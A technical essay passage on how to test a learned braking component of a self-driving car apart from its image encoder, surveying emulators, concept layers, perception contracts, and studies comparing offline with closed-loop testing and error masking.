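*FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) emulates the array. Its model takes in a recent array and a description of the new scene, and predicts the array the encoder would produce. The description covers the map, the car's own movement, and the position, size, direction and speed of each road user. It also links each road user to their earlier position, so the model does not have to match them. The predicted array goes directly into the original heads, whose weights stay fixed.

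Wu and colleagues built one version for UniAD and one for TransFuser, another driving network. UniAD's array is a grid seen from above, in which each cell represents a patch of ground. When the car moves forward 2 m, shifting the old grid back by 2 m gives a good first guess at the new one. A network then predicts only the remaining changes, such as those from moving traffic. The braking encoder's grid lies over the camera image, where a pedestrian looks larger as the car approaches, so shifting the grid would give a worse guess.

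To judge the emulator, Wu and colleagues gave the same heads the predicted array and the real one, and compared the outputs. This measures whether the outputs match, not whether they are correct, so with a good emulator the heads should make the same mistakes they make on the real array. By this measure FlowSim was competitive with simulators that generate images, and often better. It took 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per step. As in the break-even calculation, most of the time saved comes from not rendering the scene.

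Errors build up when the emulator uses its own output as the next starting point, because its training used only real arrays as starting points. Wu and colleagues reduced this drift by training the emulator to predict several steps ahead directly from the last real array, so each test begins with a recording. Testers can also compare the emulator's output with real arrays only where a camera recorded the scene. If the head brakes and the car leaves its recorded path, the emulator can continue, but there is no real array to check its output against.

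The scene description is another limit because it leaves out coats and low sun. The emulator can carry over the appearance of a pedestrian who was already in view, but has to guess that of one who steps out from behind a van. The UniAD version makes a single prediction and is trained to minimize the total absolute difference from the real array. The best prediction under that rule is the median of each number taken separately. For example, the toy encoder that produces (x, x²) might output (−2, 4), (1, 1) and (3, 9) for three equally common coats. The medians are 1 and 4, but the encoder never produces (1, 4). The TransFuser version starts from random noise, so it could in principle produce a different coat each time instead of a blend.

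FlowSim is good evidence that some learned arrays can be emulated with reasonable effort, but the supplier still needs the encoder. Wu and colleagues needed the encoder's real arrays for training, to start each test and to check the result, and a retrained encoder would require new ones.

### World models as emulators

Many robots and game-playing programs already contain a latent world model, a network that predicts how an internal array will change after an action. Such a model might serve as a ready-made emulator. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested three of them, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. It compared the arrays each model predicted several steps ahead with those the encoder produced from the real images.

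DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their predictions were inaccurate after only a few steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with its predictions alone. Performance with camera images fell sharply on two of the three tasks, because the removed parts had been compensating for the bad predictions. Good performance is therefore not evidence that the arrays are realistic, as with the stitched classifiers. FlowSim's predictions may well be better, because it learned to match a fixed encoder, while the world models learned to support control.

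*WorldGym* (2025) used a learned world model as the test environment for robot controllers. When the researchers added random noise to a controller's actions, the world model substantially overestimated how often the controller would succeed, apparently because it generated false successes for unfamiliar actions. The world model still ranked the controllers correctly, from least to most noisy. A supplier could use an emulator of that quality to choose between two versions of the braking head, but not to determine how often either one fails.

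## Designing a boundary that can be tested

All the stand-ins so far are built around the encoder's existing array. An engineer who controls the design could instead make the upstream network output something that people can specify. *One Stack to Rule them All* (2024) describes a driving system built this way. Whatever sensors the car carries, its perception software must output an overhead map of occupied space and a list of obstacles with their sizes, types, and current and predicted positions. The developers fixed these formats to make the components easy to exchange and test.

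An input like that would make the braking head about as easy to test as the hand-written function it replaced, but the head would lose any information the list leaves out. Researchers have therefore looked for boundaries that keep more of the array and still give a tester something to read or write.

### Searching a trained network for concepts

Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, proposed looking for the boundary after training. Earlier research had found that trained networks often represent concepts people would recognise, such as "foot", as directions in a layer's output space. A direction is a list of weights, one for each number the layer outputs. If a layer outputs (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and the direction for "foot" is (0, 1, 0.5), the weighted sum is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, and the concept counts as present if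 that sum exceeds a threshold.

Schwalbe and Schels, who worked at the car-parts supplier Continental, suggested six steps:

1. Find the concepts the network has learned and the neurons that represent them.
2. Prune the network heavily by deleting connections with small weights.
3. Look for a place where the remaining connections separate a part that recognises the concepts from a part that interprets them.
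4. Split the network there.
5. Measure how well the pruned and split network performs, and retrain parts of it if necessary.
6. Assess the safety of the smaller parts, and split them again if they are still too complex.

If this worked on a network that reads speed signs, a tester could type the digits "8" and "0" into the later part and check that it outputs a limit of 80.

The experiment used a small classifier that identified 15 types of German traffic sign with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Five of the types were speed limits, and Schwalbe and Schels looked for the digits on those signs in the third of the network's four convolutional blocks. They trained a small linear detector to find each digit in a window of 3 by 4 positions. A smaller window would not have worked, because the lower halves of a "3" and a "5" look the same. They scored the detector by dividing the area where its prediction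 and the true digit overlapped by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match would score 1. The best score for the digit "3" was 0.473. At that score, if the two areas were the same size, about 64 per cent of each would overlap the other.

That score depends partly on the search method. The detector that reached 0.473 started with weights that Schwalbe and Schels had already trained on single windows with and without the digit. Without this step, the same method scored 0.094, so a low score does not prove that the network lacks the concept. Encouragingly, Schwalbe and Schels could set more than half of a successful detector's weights to zero without harming it, so the digit may depend on fairly few of the layer's numbers.

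The experiment tested only whether a search can find concepts. Schwalbe and Schels did not split the classifier or test its parts, and left the harder case of pedestrian detection to future work. Finding a direction for "3" doesn't show that the later layers rely on it. If those layers also use other information, a split that passes on only the digits will change the network's answers.

Salay and colleagues objected that structure found in a trained network may disappear at the next retraining. Schwalbe and Schels proposed a partial answer called concept enforcement. Engineers choose the concepts in advance, write rules about them, such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian", and check the rules with an automatic solver. If the network breaks a rule, they retrain it on counterexamples or with a modified measure of error. Because the concepts are then part of the requirements, every new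 release has to contain them.

### A concept layer in a real car

A later system, CW-Net, uses concepts to explain a car's driving decisions. Motional, a developer of self-driving cars, built it with researchers at MIT and ran it on a private test track and on public roads around Las Vegas, with a safety operator in the driver's seat. According to Motional, when the car brakes, the system can report which concept triggered the braking. The company calls these explanations "causally faithful" and contrasts them with explanations in ordinary language, which are understandable but may be inaccurate.

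If the part that chooses the action depends only on concept scores, a tester can write its input by hand, for example 0.9 for "pedestrian ahead" and 0.1 for everything else. The road trials had a different purpose, so they are not evidence about what such a unit test would find.

A concept score can also carry information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose the two parts train together and the score for "pedestrian ahead" is 0.90 in dry weather and 0.93 in rain. The later part can learn to use the difference, and a tester who enters 0.9 every time will never see how the car behaves in rain. Rounding every score to "yes" or "no" would prevent this, but it would also discard the detector's uncertainty, which a careful driver would want to know.

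### A contract for the braking head

A readable format does not specify how accurate its contents must be. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that a neural component's interface has to specify much more than a format, so that downstream software does not treat an uncertain prediction as a fact. It recommends contracts, in which each unit guarantees certain properties as long as certain assumptions hold. Engineers then test the next unit on the assumption that those guarantees are true.

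Suppose the upstream network now takes in several images and reports a pedestrian's distance and closing speed, and the head receives only those two numbers. A contract might look like this:

| | Upstream network | Braking head |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes | Daylight without heavy rain; a pedestrian in the car's path, within 50 m and at least half visible; a steady closing speed of 5 to 15 m/s | Every report meets the upstream guarantee |
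| Guarantees | It reports the pedestrian, with the distance within 10 per cent, the speed within 0.5 m/s, and a delay of at most 0.2 seconds | It brakes whenever the true time to impact is below 3 seconds |

The original rule, which brakes if the reported time is below 3 seconds, violates this contract. A pedestrian 14 m away and closing at 5 m/s is 2.8 seconds from impact. The upstream network may report 15.4 m and 4.5 m/s, which gives 3.4 seconds, so the car does not brake. A tester who tried only the exact values, 14 m and 5 m/s, would have passed the rule.

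The engineer can calculate a safe threshold. If the true time is below 3 seconds, the distance is less than 3v, where v is the closing speed. A report 0.2 seconds old shows a distance of less than 3.2v, and an error of 10 per cent can raise that to 3.52v. The reported speed is at least v − 0.5. The reported time is therefore below

3.52v / (v − 0.5),

which is largest at the lowest speed. At 5 m/s it is 17.6 / 4.5 ≈ 3.9 seconds, so a threshold of 4 seconds is enough over the whole range.

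If the head is a trained network, the tester can check it without the encoder on a grid of possible reports. Distances from 0 to 55 m and speeds from 4.5 to 15.5 m/s, both in steps of 0.1, make 551 × 111 = 61,161 inputs, which a computer can run in minutes. But the tolerance makes the car more cautious. At 5 m/s it may now brake for a pedestrian 24.4 m away, although the requirement applies only below 15 m.

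*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) studies the same kind of mistake in a simulated warehouse robot. The robot's perception, localization and drive have fixed contracts, and engineers can replace the controller. The case study examines whether a controller accepted on its mission performance alone can make the robot unsafe by ignoring a tolerance in another component's guarantee. During the live runs, the controller receives the oldest observation that the perception contract allows.

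### Checking the upstream guarantee

A contract moves the difficult part of the problem upstream, to showing that the network keeps its guarantee. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines a perception contract as a set M(x) of permitted reports for each true state x. For a pedestrian at 15 m and 5 m/s, the contract above permits distances from 13.5 to 17.6 m and speeds from 4.5 to 5.5 m/s. The contract must meet two conditions. Conformance means that the real perception module's reports always lie within M(x) in the environments covered. Correctness means that the car stays safe whichever permitted report the controller receives.

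An engineer can often prove correctness, as in the threshold calculation. Conformance depends on how a neural network responds to rain, fog and light, so researchers check it on recorded data. A test team can produce the images with known distances that this check needs, but the check can't cover every possible image.

Miao and colleagues used the idea in reverse while the car was driving. Their program estimates which true states could have produced a given report, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. Under the braking contract, a report of 17.6 m at a true speed of 5 m/s could mean a pedestrian is anywhere from 15 to 19.6 m away, so the car would act as if the distance were 15 m. To estimate the possible states, they trained a neural network that also estimates its own uncertainty.

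Miao and colleagues tested this in simulation on cars that follow a lane and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios where the original system had violated its safety requirement. They attribute the 12 failures to cases where the set learned from data did not fully conform, meaning that it left out the true state. The contract therefore failed where it was hardest to check, and a unit test of the controller would not have revealed the problem.

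Engineers also have to decide what perception must report. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) argues that perception is usually underspecified because rules about driving behaviour do not apply to it directly. It therefore counts an object as relevant if the minimum rules of behaviour require some action in response to it, whichever planner the car uses. The 50 m limit in the braking contract follows the same reasoning. At 15 m/s, a pedestrian 3 seconds away is at 45 m, and a report 0.2 seconds old shows the pedestrian at 48 m.

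Researchers often leave such assumptions unstated. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control and verification of systems such as cars and robots. The papers often underspecified their assumptions about sensing and perception, and rarely stated those about neural components explicitly. A supplier copying a contract from the literature would therefore often have to write the upstream half from scratch.

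The braking contract is manageable because only two numbers cross the boundary. Suppose an encoder passes the head an array (a, b) and guarantees only that a is above 1 when a pedestrian is near. The head brakes if a − b is above 0.5. The array (2, 3) meets the guarantee, but a − b is −1, so the car does not brake. The engineer also needs a guarantee about b. The original braking head receives 1,048,576 numbers, and the engineer would need guarantees about every combination of them that affects its decision.

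### Interfaces defined by data

If nobody can write down all the relevant properties, engineers could derive them from recordings. Blödel, Klamann and Peters (2024) took this approach in *Towards a Data-Based Interface Definition to Support a Modular Safety Approval* because it is difficult to show that a specification is complete using methods based on expert knowledge. They combined several methods, inspired by software contracts, into a framework that builds an interface definition from data, with the aim of approving and updating modules separately. As a proof of concept, they tried it on a simulated automated vehicle in a restricted set of driving conditions.

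In the braking example, a simple version could start from 100,000 recorded pairs of distance and speed. The engineer marks out the region these pairs occupy and tests the head throughout it. The region has to describe combinations, because 5 m and 15 m/s may each be common in the recordings but never occur together. When the customer retrains the upstream network, the engineer runs the new version on the same drives. The head's test results still apply if the network's outputs stay inside the region, but the head needs new tests wherever they fall outside it.

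Ullrich and colleagues see data-based definitions as a response to the growing use of learned components. They also think engineers could extend the approach to modules whose decisions depend on each other. But the next drive may fall outside a region drawn from past drives. If two numbers describe each recording, 100,000 recordings can fill most of the region, but with a million numbers they would be thinly scattered. Retraining could then move all of them without changing how the car drives.

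### Readable outputs beside the learned array

Many developers keep the learned array and add a decoder, a network that turns the array into something people can read. Ullrich and colleagues distinguish designs that produce a separate readable version for people from designs that use the readable version as the interface. A tester can write an input for the head only if the head takes in the readable version.

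Waymo says the readable part of its model's output, such as objects and road elements, lets the car check while driving that its decisions are correct and safe, makes large simulations efficient, and provides feedback for evaluation and training. In Tsui's diagram, the final decoder receives both the objects and the embeddings, so the objects may directly influence the driving action. A tester could write the objects by hand but would still need an encoder to produce the embeddings.

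The readable part also makes another unit easier to test. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a backstop against collisions. A tester can write a trajectory that passes through a pedestrian and see whether the layer rejects it, without knowing how the driving model plans. Waymo says this layer also uses AI, so parts of it may be as hard to specify as the driving model. The check also depends on what the car has detected. Waymo's foundation model supplies both the trajectories and signals for validating them, and if both depended on an encoder that had missed the pedestrian, the layer could approve a collision course.

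NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software pairs an end-to-end system with a safety-certified system for perception and planning. If the certified system detects pedestrians by itself, an error in the end-to-end encoder won't necessarily affect its detections. The manufacturer has to build and maintain both systems, and pairing them doesn't make the end-to-end head any easier to test by itself.

Wayve's driving model appears to make decisions without directly using its readable outputs. According to *Wayve*, a technical analysis by an outside writer, the company decodes the model's internal state into depth, movement, traffic-light states and labels for each part of the image. These outputs serve as extra training targets and help with interpretation and safety checks.

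### Whether the head uses what the decoder shows

A correct decoder output shows that the array contains some information, which the head may not use. For example, the toy encoder turns x into (x, x²), a decoder reports x by copying the first number, and the head h2 outputs the second. If rain makes the encoder produce (2, 0) instead of (2, 4), the decoder still correctly reports 2 but the head outputs 0, so an engineer who checked only the decoder would miss the fault. If rain instead spoils only the first number, the decoder's output is wrong but the head's is still correct.

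Written explanations raise the same doubt. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 2 Super produces a trajectory and a written explanation of why the car should follow it. NVIDIA says this helps engineers find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. If the text mentions a pedestrian but the trajectory still runs through the crossing, the failure may well be in the choice of action. If the text omits the pedestrian, the model may have missed them, or it may have detected them and left them out. Motional had this weakness of natural-language explanations in mind.

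An engineer can look for a causal link by changing the array until the decoded distance rises from 12 to 40 m and checking whether the head stops braking. But many different changes can raise the decoded distance this way, and some produce arrays that no street scene would. The engineer can avoid such arrays by moving the pedestrian in a simulator, then compare the decoded distance with the head's score over thousands of scenes. If the decoded distance is the same in two scenes but the head brakes in only one, the head is using something the decoder does not show. This is an integration test because it needs the encoder, but the decoder makes the results easier to interpret.

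The doubt disappears if the decoded output is the head's only input, as in the contract with two numbers. Any information missing from those numbers is then unavailable to the head.

### The price of a narrow boundary

Suppose 100 pedestrians are waiting at the kerb. Fifty are looking at their phones, and 10 of them will step into the road. The other 50 are watching the car, and 1 of them will step out. Each unnecessary stop carries a penalty of 1, and each failure to brake early for someone who steps out carries a penalty of 20.

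An object list without gaze direction has the same entry for all 100 people. Braking for everyone causes 89 unnecessary stops, for a penalty of 89, while braking for nobody causes 11 late reactions, for a penalty of 11 × 20 = 220. The best possible head using this list therefore has a penalty of 89. An array that preserves gaze lets the head brake only for the people on their phones, which causes 40 unnecessary stops and one late reaction, for a penalty of 40 + 20 = 60. More training cannot close this gap because the list does not contain gaze direction.

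The loss depends on the decision as well as the list of fields. If the penalty for a late reaction were 100 instead of 20, the best head would brake for everyone with either input, and gaze would make no difference. When gaze does matter, the designers can add a field for it and bring the overall penalty back to 60. But they have to think of gaze in advance, label it in the training images, specify how accurate it must be and test it. Waymo prefers large models partly because they let the data, rather than "brittle human priors", determine what is relevant.

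How much a narrow boundary reduces performance on real roads is harder to estimate. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that by 2024 and 2025, end-to-end networks had begun to score higher than modular systems on performance and passenger comfort. These networks had also trained on data from large fleets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the boundary. Wang and colleagues attribute lost information, incompatible modules and difficulty in using large datasets to poor interfaces, but these are separate problems, and a better-designed interface might solve some of them.

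Researchers could measure any loss in driving performance directly by training the same encoder and head twice on the same drives, once joined by an array and once by a list, and comparing collisions and unnecessary stops. Such figures are scarce. Miao and colleagues measured a related effect, the delay caused by acting on the riskiest interpretation of a report. In the scenarios their method corrected, the car took 2.8 per cent longer on average to finish. That small delay is worth accepting to avoid a collision, but their controller needed only a few quantities, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead and the car's position in its lane. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross is much harder to describe in so few numbers.

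## What isolated tests miss and what integrated tests hide

If the braking head needs more than a few readable numbers, the supplier has to test it on recorded or emulated arrays, or the customer has to test it together with the encoder. Researchers have compared what isolated and integrated tests find, but mostly on complete driving networks or on modules that exchange readable data, so their results apply only partly to the braking head.

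### A missing encoder and a missing feedback loop

A test of the head can differ from real driving in two separate ways. It may leave out the encoder, so the head receives invented or emulated arrays. It may also leave out the feedback loop, as in replay, so the head's decision doesn't affect its next input.

| | Inputs fixed in advance | Each decision changes the next input |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or emulated arrays | Head tested on a file of invented arrays | Head tested with an emulator and a simulator |
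| Arrays from the real encoder | Head tested on a recorded drive | Encoder and head drive a simulated or real car |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of unrealistic arrays, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the missing loop. The best-known experiment on isolated and integrated testing of driving networks compares the columns only in the bottom row.

### Three steering networks in 90 scenarios

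In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested three open-source steering networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda. They ran each network through 90 simulated scenarios, enough to cover every pair of settings for 32 features such as weather, road type and lane markings.

Each scenario provided two tests. In the offline test, the network received a fixed sequence of images, and the researchers compared its steering angles with those the simulator calculated from the shape of the road. The network passed if the average error was below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test ("online testing" in the study), the network steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about 1 m of the centre of its lane.

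| Network | Passed both | Failed both | Passed only offline | Passed only in the closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 |

The two tests disagreed in 45.5, 63.3 and 60.0 per cent of scenarios respectively. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed offline but the car strayed too far in the closed-loop test. In the other two, the network failed offline but passed in the closed loop, where the road was short and the car would have strayed further on a longer one. The offline test caught 74 of the 224 closed-loop failures, about a third.

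In one scenario, every steering error was below 1 degree, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre of the lane. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If a car has 2.7 m between its axles and its front wheels point 1 degree too far to one side, then over a distance s it drifts sideways by about

s² × tan 1° / (2 × 2.7).

After 21.5 m, or 2.6 seconds at 30 km/h, the car has drifted 1.5 m. In the offline test, the next image shows the road from the correct position, so a 1-degree error has no further consequences. In the closed loop, the camera moves with the car, and the network has to steer back from positions that may have been rare in its training data.

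The pass mark may explain some of the disagreement. Ul Haq and colleagues chose 2.5 degrees as the error that would take a car 1 m off centre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is right for a car travelling in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course. But if the front wheels point 2.5 degrees off, the car keeps turning and would drift about 4 m in that time, so the offline test may have been too easy to pass. The researchers report that halving the pass mark changed the counts but not their conclusion.

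They also looked for conditions in which an offline test would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, they had found no rule that predicted agreement with more than 71 per cent accuracy. They had more success predicting disagreement. On curved roads, Autumn's two results differed about 95 per cent of the time.

This study is often relevant to arguments about isolated testing, but it does not show that a head needs its encoder. All three networks received complete images in both tests, and Chauffeur's image encoder and recurrent part ran together throughout. The gap comes from the missing feedback loop, not from unrealistic representations. A customer who runs the real encoder and head together on a recorded drive would miss the same failures as a supplier who replays the saved arrays.

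### A replication that disagreed

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated a smaller first version of the experiment, described in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019). They had two main objections to the earlier study's comparison of offline and closed-loop results.

An average over a whole drive can hide a short burst of large errors. Suppose a network is 0.5 degrees off for 57 seconds and 12 degrees off for the last 3, when the car leaves the road. The average error is (57 × 0.5 + 3 × 12) / 60 ≈ 1.1 degrees, so the network passes the test.

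The other objection was that the reference angles came from the simulator's autopilot, which followed a different path from the network. If the network has let the car drift half a metre to the left, it should steer back to the right, but the reference angles don't include that correction if the autopilot never left the centre.

Stocco and his colleagues used a small radio-controlled car on an 11 m track, along with a simulated copy of both. They trained new versions of Autumn and Chauffeur and made them fail by adding fog, blur, noise and other disturbances to the camera images. For each failure, they took only the 3 seconds before the car left the track and compared the network's steering angle in each frame with the angle a human driver had chosen in the most similar training image.

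With this method, offline and closed-loop results in the simulator agreed in 94 per cent of cases for Autumn and 100 per cent for Chauffeur. On the physical car, they agreed in 83 and 86 per cent of cases respectively. When the researchers went back to averaging over whole drives, the offline test again missed many failures.

The networks in the replication therefore made large errors shortly before most failures. But the frames that revealed those errors came from the closed-loop drives, and the researchers could choose the right 3 seconds only because they knew when the car had failed. A team with only a recording of good driving has neither the frames nor the time of failure. The disturbances may also have caused larger errors than the slow drift in the original experiment. The replication is good evidence that offline measurements can help explain a failure, but weaker evidence that they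 can predict one.

Stocco and colleagues take a more favourable view. They think their results strongly support offline testing, though not as a replacement for road tests. In *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), an earlier comparison of simulated and physical cars, they had written that "offline testing alone is not a viable option". In that study, the networks' steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between the simulator and the physical car, but the cars' paths were not.

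The replication also found false alarms. On the physical car, the offline test reported a failure in 9 of the 36 cases where the car stayed on the track. In one of those 9, the network began to steer left a few frames before the human driver had. The test counted this difference as a large error, although the car drove safely.

### Newer networks and better offline scores

The networks in these experiments date from a 2016 competition, and the 2021 figures are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since built larger driving networks and developed offline scores that measure more than how far a network's steering differs from a human's.

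*DriveE2E* (2025) tested five end-to-end driving models both offline and in the closed loop. The model with the largest offline error, AD-MLP, also drove worst in the closed loop. Two stronger models, UniAD and VAD, did not follow this pattern, so the offline scores were more reliable for identifying the worst model than for ranking the good ones.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from comparing published scores on two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores a planned path on recorded scenes, partly by whether it would cause a collision and how much progress the car would make. Bench2Drive scores the model as it drives in a simulator. For the eight methods with complete results on both, the rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks ranked the methods in the same order. Older offline scores, which measure only the distance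 from the human driver's path, had shown no reliable correlation with closed-loop driving.

The results are less encouraging for safety testing, because NAVSIM's collision score had a correlation of only 0.45 with overall closed-loop performance, too weak to distinguish from chance with eight methods. The correlation for its progress score was 0.83. Very cautious methods ranked high in NAVSIM but lost points in the closed loop for driving slowly or running out of time. Even a perfect correlation would only make the scores reliable for ranking methods, and would not identify each method's faults.

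*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives several reasons for the remaining gap besides the effect of the model's decisions on its next input. Offline scores can penalise a valid alternative, such as passing a parked van a little later than the human driver did. Other road users in a recording also don't react to what the model does, so a driver who would have given way keeps coming.

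The survey's last reason is that the closed-loop result depends on the simulator and on the controller that carries out the planned path, so when the two tests disagree, the offline result isn't always wrong. The survey recommends using at least one test of each kind. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that offline tests cannot measure how well a model recovers from its own mistakes, and treats their scores only as supporting evidence.

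### Errors that the rest of the system absorbs

A closed-loop test can also miss faults, because a wrong output from one module does not always change what the car does. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng et al., 2025) measured how often errors in a single module lead to a visible failure. It tested Pylot, an open-source driving system with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, in the CARLA simulator.

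The researchers chose 100 scenarios that Pylot had completed normally and added random errors to the output of one module at a time. For perception, they enlarged, shrank or shifted the boxes around detected objects. For prediction and planning, they moved points along the paths. They ran each experiment three times, with these average results:

| Module | Small errors | Medium errors | Large errors |
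|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | up to 10%: 3% of scenarios failed | up to 20%: 4% failed | up to 50%: 19% failed |
| Prediction | up to 0.1 m: 1% failed | up to 0.5 m: 17% failed | up to 1 m: 45% failed |
| Planning | up to 0.1 m: 3% failed | up to 0.2 m: 15% failed | up to 0.5 m: 31% failed |

The paper prints 6 per cent for medium perception errors, but its three runs, at 3, 1 and 9 per cent, average about 4.

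Most scenarios therefore ended without a failure, even when the errors were large. A tester who checked only whether the car crashed would usually have concluded that a damaged module was sound. This is masking, in which an error in one unit causes no visible failure because other units compensate for it.

Some masked errors are not worth repairing. A bounding box that is 10 per cent too large around a distant parked car may make no difference to any reasonable planner. Random errors may also be easier to absorb than persistent ones, because a planner can reduce them by averaging over several frames. Averaging does not help if the detector always places pedestrians 1 m too far to the left.

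An aerial tracking system shows how a component can absorb errors and also add new ones. *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) studies a system in which neural networks detect vehicles in aerial images and a Kalman filter follows one of them. The filter predicts the vehicle's next position from its past movement, then corrects the prediction with the nearest suitable detection. The researchers altered images slightly so that the networks missed the vehicle.

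The complete system tolerated some of these misses because the filter can continue for a while on its own predictions. But without a detection, its estimate of the vehicle's position becomes less certain, and it searches a wider area. In heavy traffic, the nearest detection in that area could be a different vehicle. Sun and colleagues concluded that the system had a further source of uncertainty that tests of the networks alone could not reveal.

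Luck can also hide a weakness. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car approaching a green light that it can pass without changing speed. A careful car and a reckless one would both pass this test. The paper also examined whether eight open autopilots had a property that testers often take for granted, which is that a car able to complete a manoeuvre can also complete it when started from any point along the way. Most lacked this property or a related one, so one successful drive may be weak evidence about similar drives.

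### How masking multiplies the number of tests

Suppose the braking head makes a wrong decision on 1 input in 1,000, and 1 wrong decision in 10 causes a visible failure. In the other nine cases, the head may make the right decision on the next image, or the pedestrian may step back. A tester who checks the head's output would see an error on 1 input in 1,000, but one who checks only the car's behaviour would see a failure on 1 in 10,000.

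The first tester needs about 3,000 independent tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such event, and the second needs about 30,000. In general, if the head errs with probability p and a share q of its errors becomes visible, the first tester needs about 3/p tests and the second about 3/(pq).

The MoDitector percentages count failed drives, and each drive contains many outputs from the damaged module, so the percentages don't estimate q. The share of single errors that cause a failure could be much smaller.

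The difference in time can be far more than tenfold. An encoder that takes 10 milliseconds per image can process 3,000 images in 30 seconds. The 2021 steering study needed half an hour per scenario, and at that rate 30,000 drives would take 15,000 hours. A drive contains many images, so it may test many decisions, but successive images are too similar to count as independent tests.

The first tester needs fewer tests because of checking the head's decision directly. Leaving out the encoder does not reduce the number, so these figures do not by themselves favour isolated testing. If the encoder and head run together and the tester compares the head's decision with the right answer for each image, 3,000 tests are still enough, and there are no invented arrays that could distort the results.

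The encoder's own errors are harder to observe. If the encoder loses most of the information about a pedestrian's legs but the network's head still triggers braking because of the torso, the output is correct and neither tester notices the loss.

A masked error can become visible when another part changes. If a later version of the car has no separate emergency-braking function, the share of the head's errors that cause a failure might rise from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2. The failure rate would then rise from 1 in 10,000 inputs to 1 in 2,000, even though the head has not changed.

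### Finding the part that failed

When an integrated test fails, engineers have to find out which part caused the failure. MoDitector reports that two existing programs that search for dangerous scenarios found 363 collisions in total. Of these, 237, or 65 per cent, could not be attributed to a single module, usually because several had made errors beforehand. Of the other 126, prediction accounted for 74 and control for only 5. A team that relies on such a search may learn little about modules other than the weakest, though fixing that one first may be sensible.

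MoDitector searches for collisions in which only one chosen module has made a significant error. It measures each module's error relative to the input that module actually received. If perception places a pedestrian 0.4 m too far to the right, MoDitector shifts the pedestrian's true future path by the same 0.4 m before comparing it with the predicted path, so that the perception error does not count against the prediction module. MoDitector found an average of 216.7 collisions caused by a single module, compared with 79.0 for the best of the other programs tested.

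*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a fatal crash between an automated test car and a woman pushing a bicycle. The car detected her 5.2 seconds before the collision but classified her as a stationary vehicle. At 1.5 seconds before the collision, when she had entered its lane, the car classified her as an unknown stationary object and planned a path around her that ignored her movement. Each time her classification changed, the car lost the record of her earlier positions.

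The predicted path was wrong, but this error alone did not show whether the prediction component was at fault or had received bad information from perception. A better planner might also have coped with the uncertainty. Engineers looking for the cause have a lot of data to search, since a driving system can produce more than 100 messages a second, and one planning message can contain over 1,000 numbers.

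Wan and colleagues built a tool that finds which component of a self-driving system caused a crash by replacing one component at a time with an ideal version. The simulator tracks the position of every road user, so it can supply perfect perception. If the car still crashes with perfect perception, the tool tries an ideal version of another component. On a set of real software bugs, it identified the responsible component every time. When artificial faults were included, it found the responsible message in more than 98 per cent of cases, within 20 minutes.

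This method does not work between the braking encoder and head. A simulator can supply the pedestrian's true distance, but not the ideal array for this head. An engineer can replace the head's final output with the correct decision, but that prevents the collision whether the encoder or the head was at fault.

Integrated tests may also give different results when repeated. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran one scenario 20 times with the same version of Apollo, Baidu's driving system. The car avoided a collision in 16 runs and crashed in four. If the true chance of failure is 20 per cent, an engineer needs 14 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure again. Among 6,158 scenarios, the researchers found 187 in which collisions occurred in some runs but not others.

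Apollo's planner always gives the same output for the same input, so the variation comes from the timing of the messages it receives. Huai and colleagues recorded the messages during complete simulations and searched for the combination of messages the planner had used at each moment. Running the planner alone on these combinations reproduced the faulty decisions behind 658 collision failures every time and cut the time needed to reproduce failures by 44 to 78 per cent.

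In that study, the failure appeared in the integrated test and could then be repeated in the isolated one. The planner's inputs were readable values such as positions and traffic-light states, but a supplier could examine the braking head the same way by replaying arrays that the customer saved during a failed drive.

### Repairs that disturb other parts

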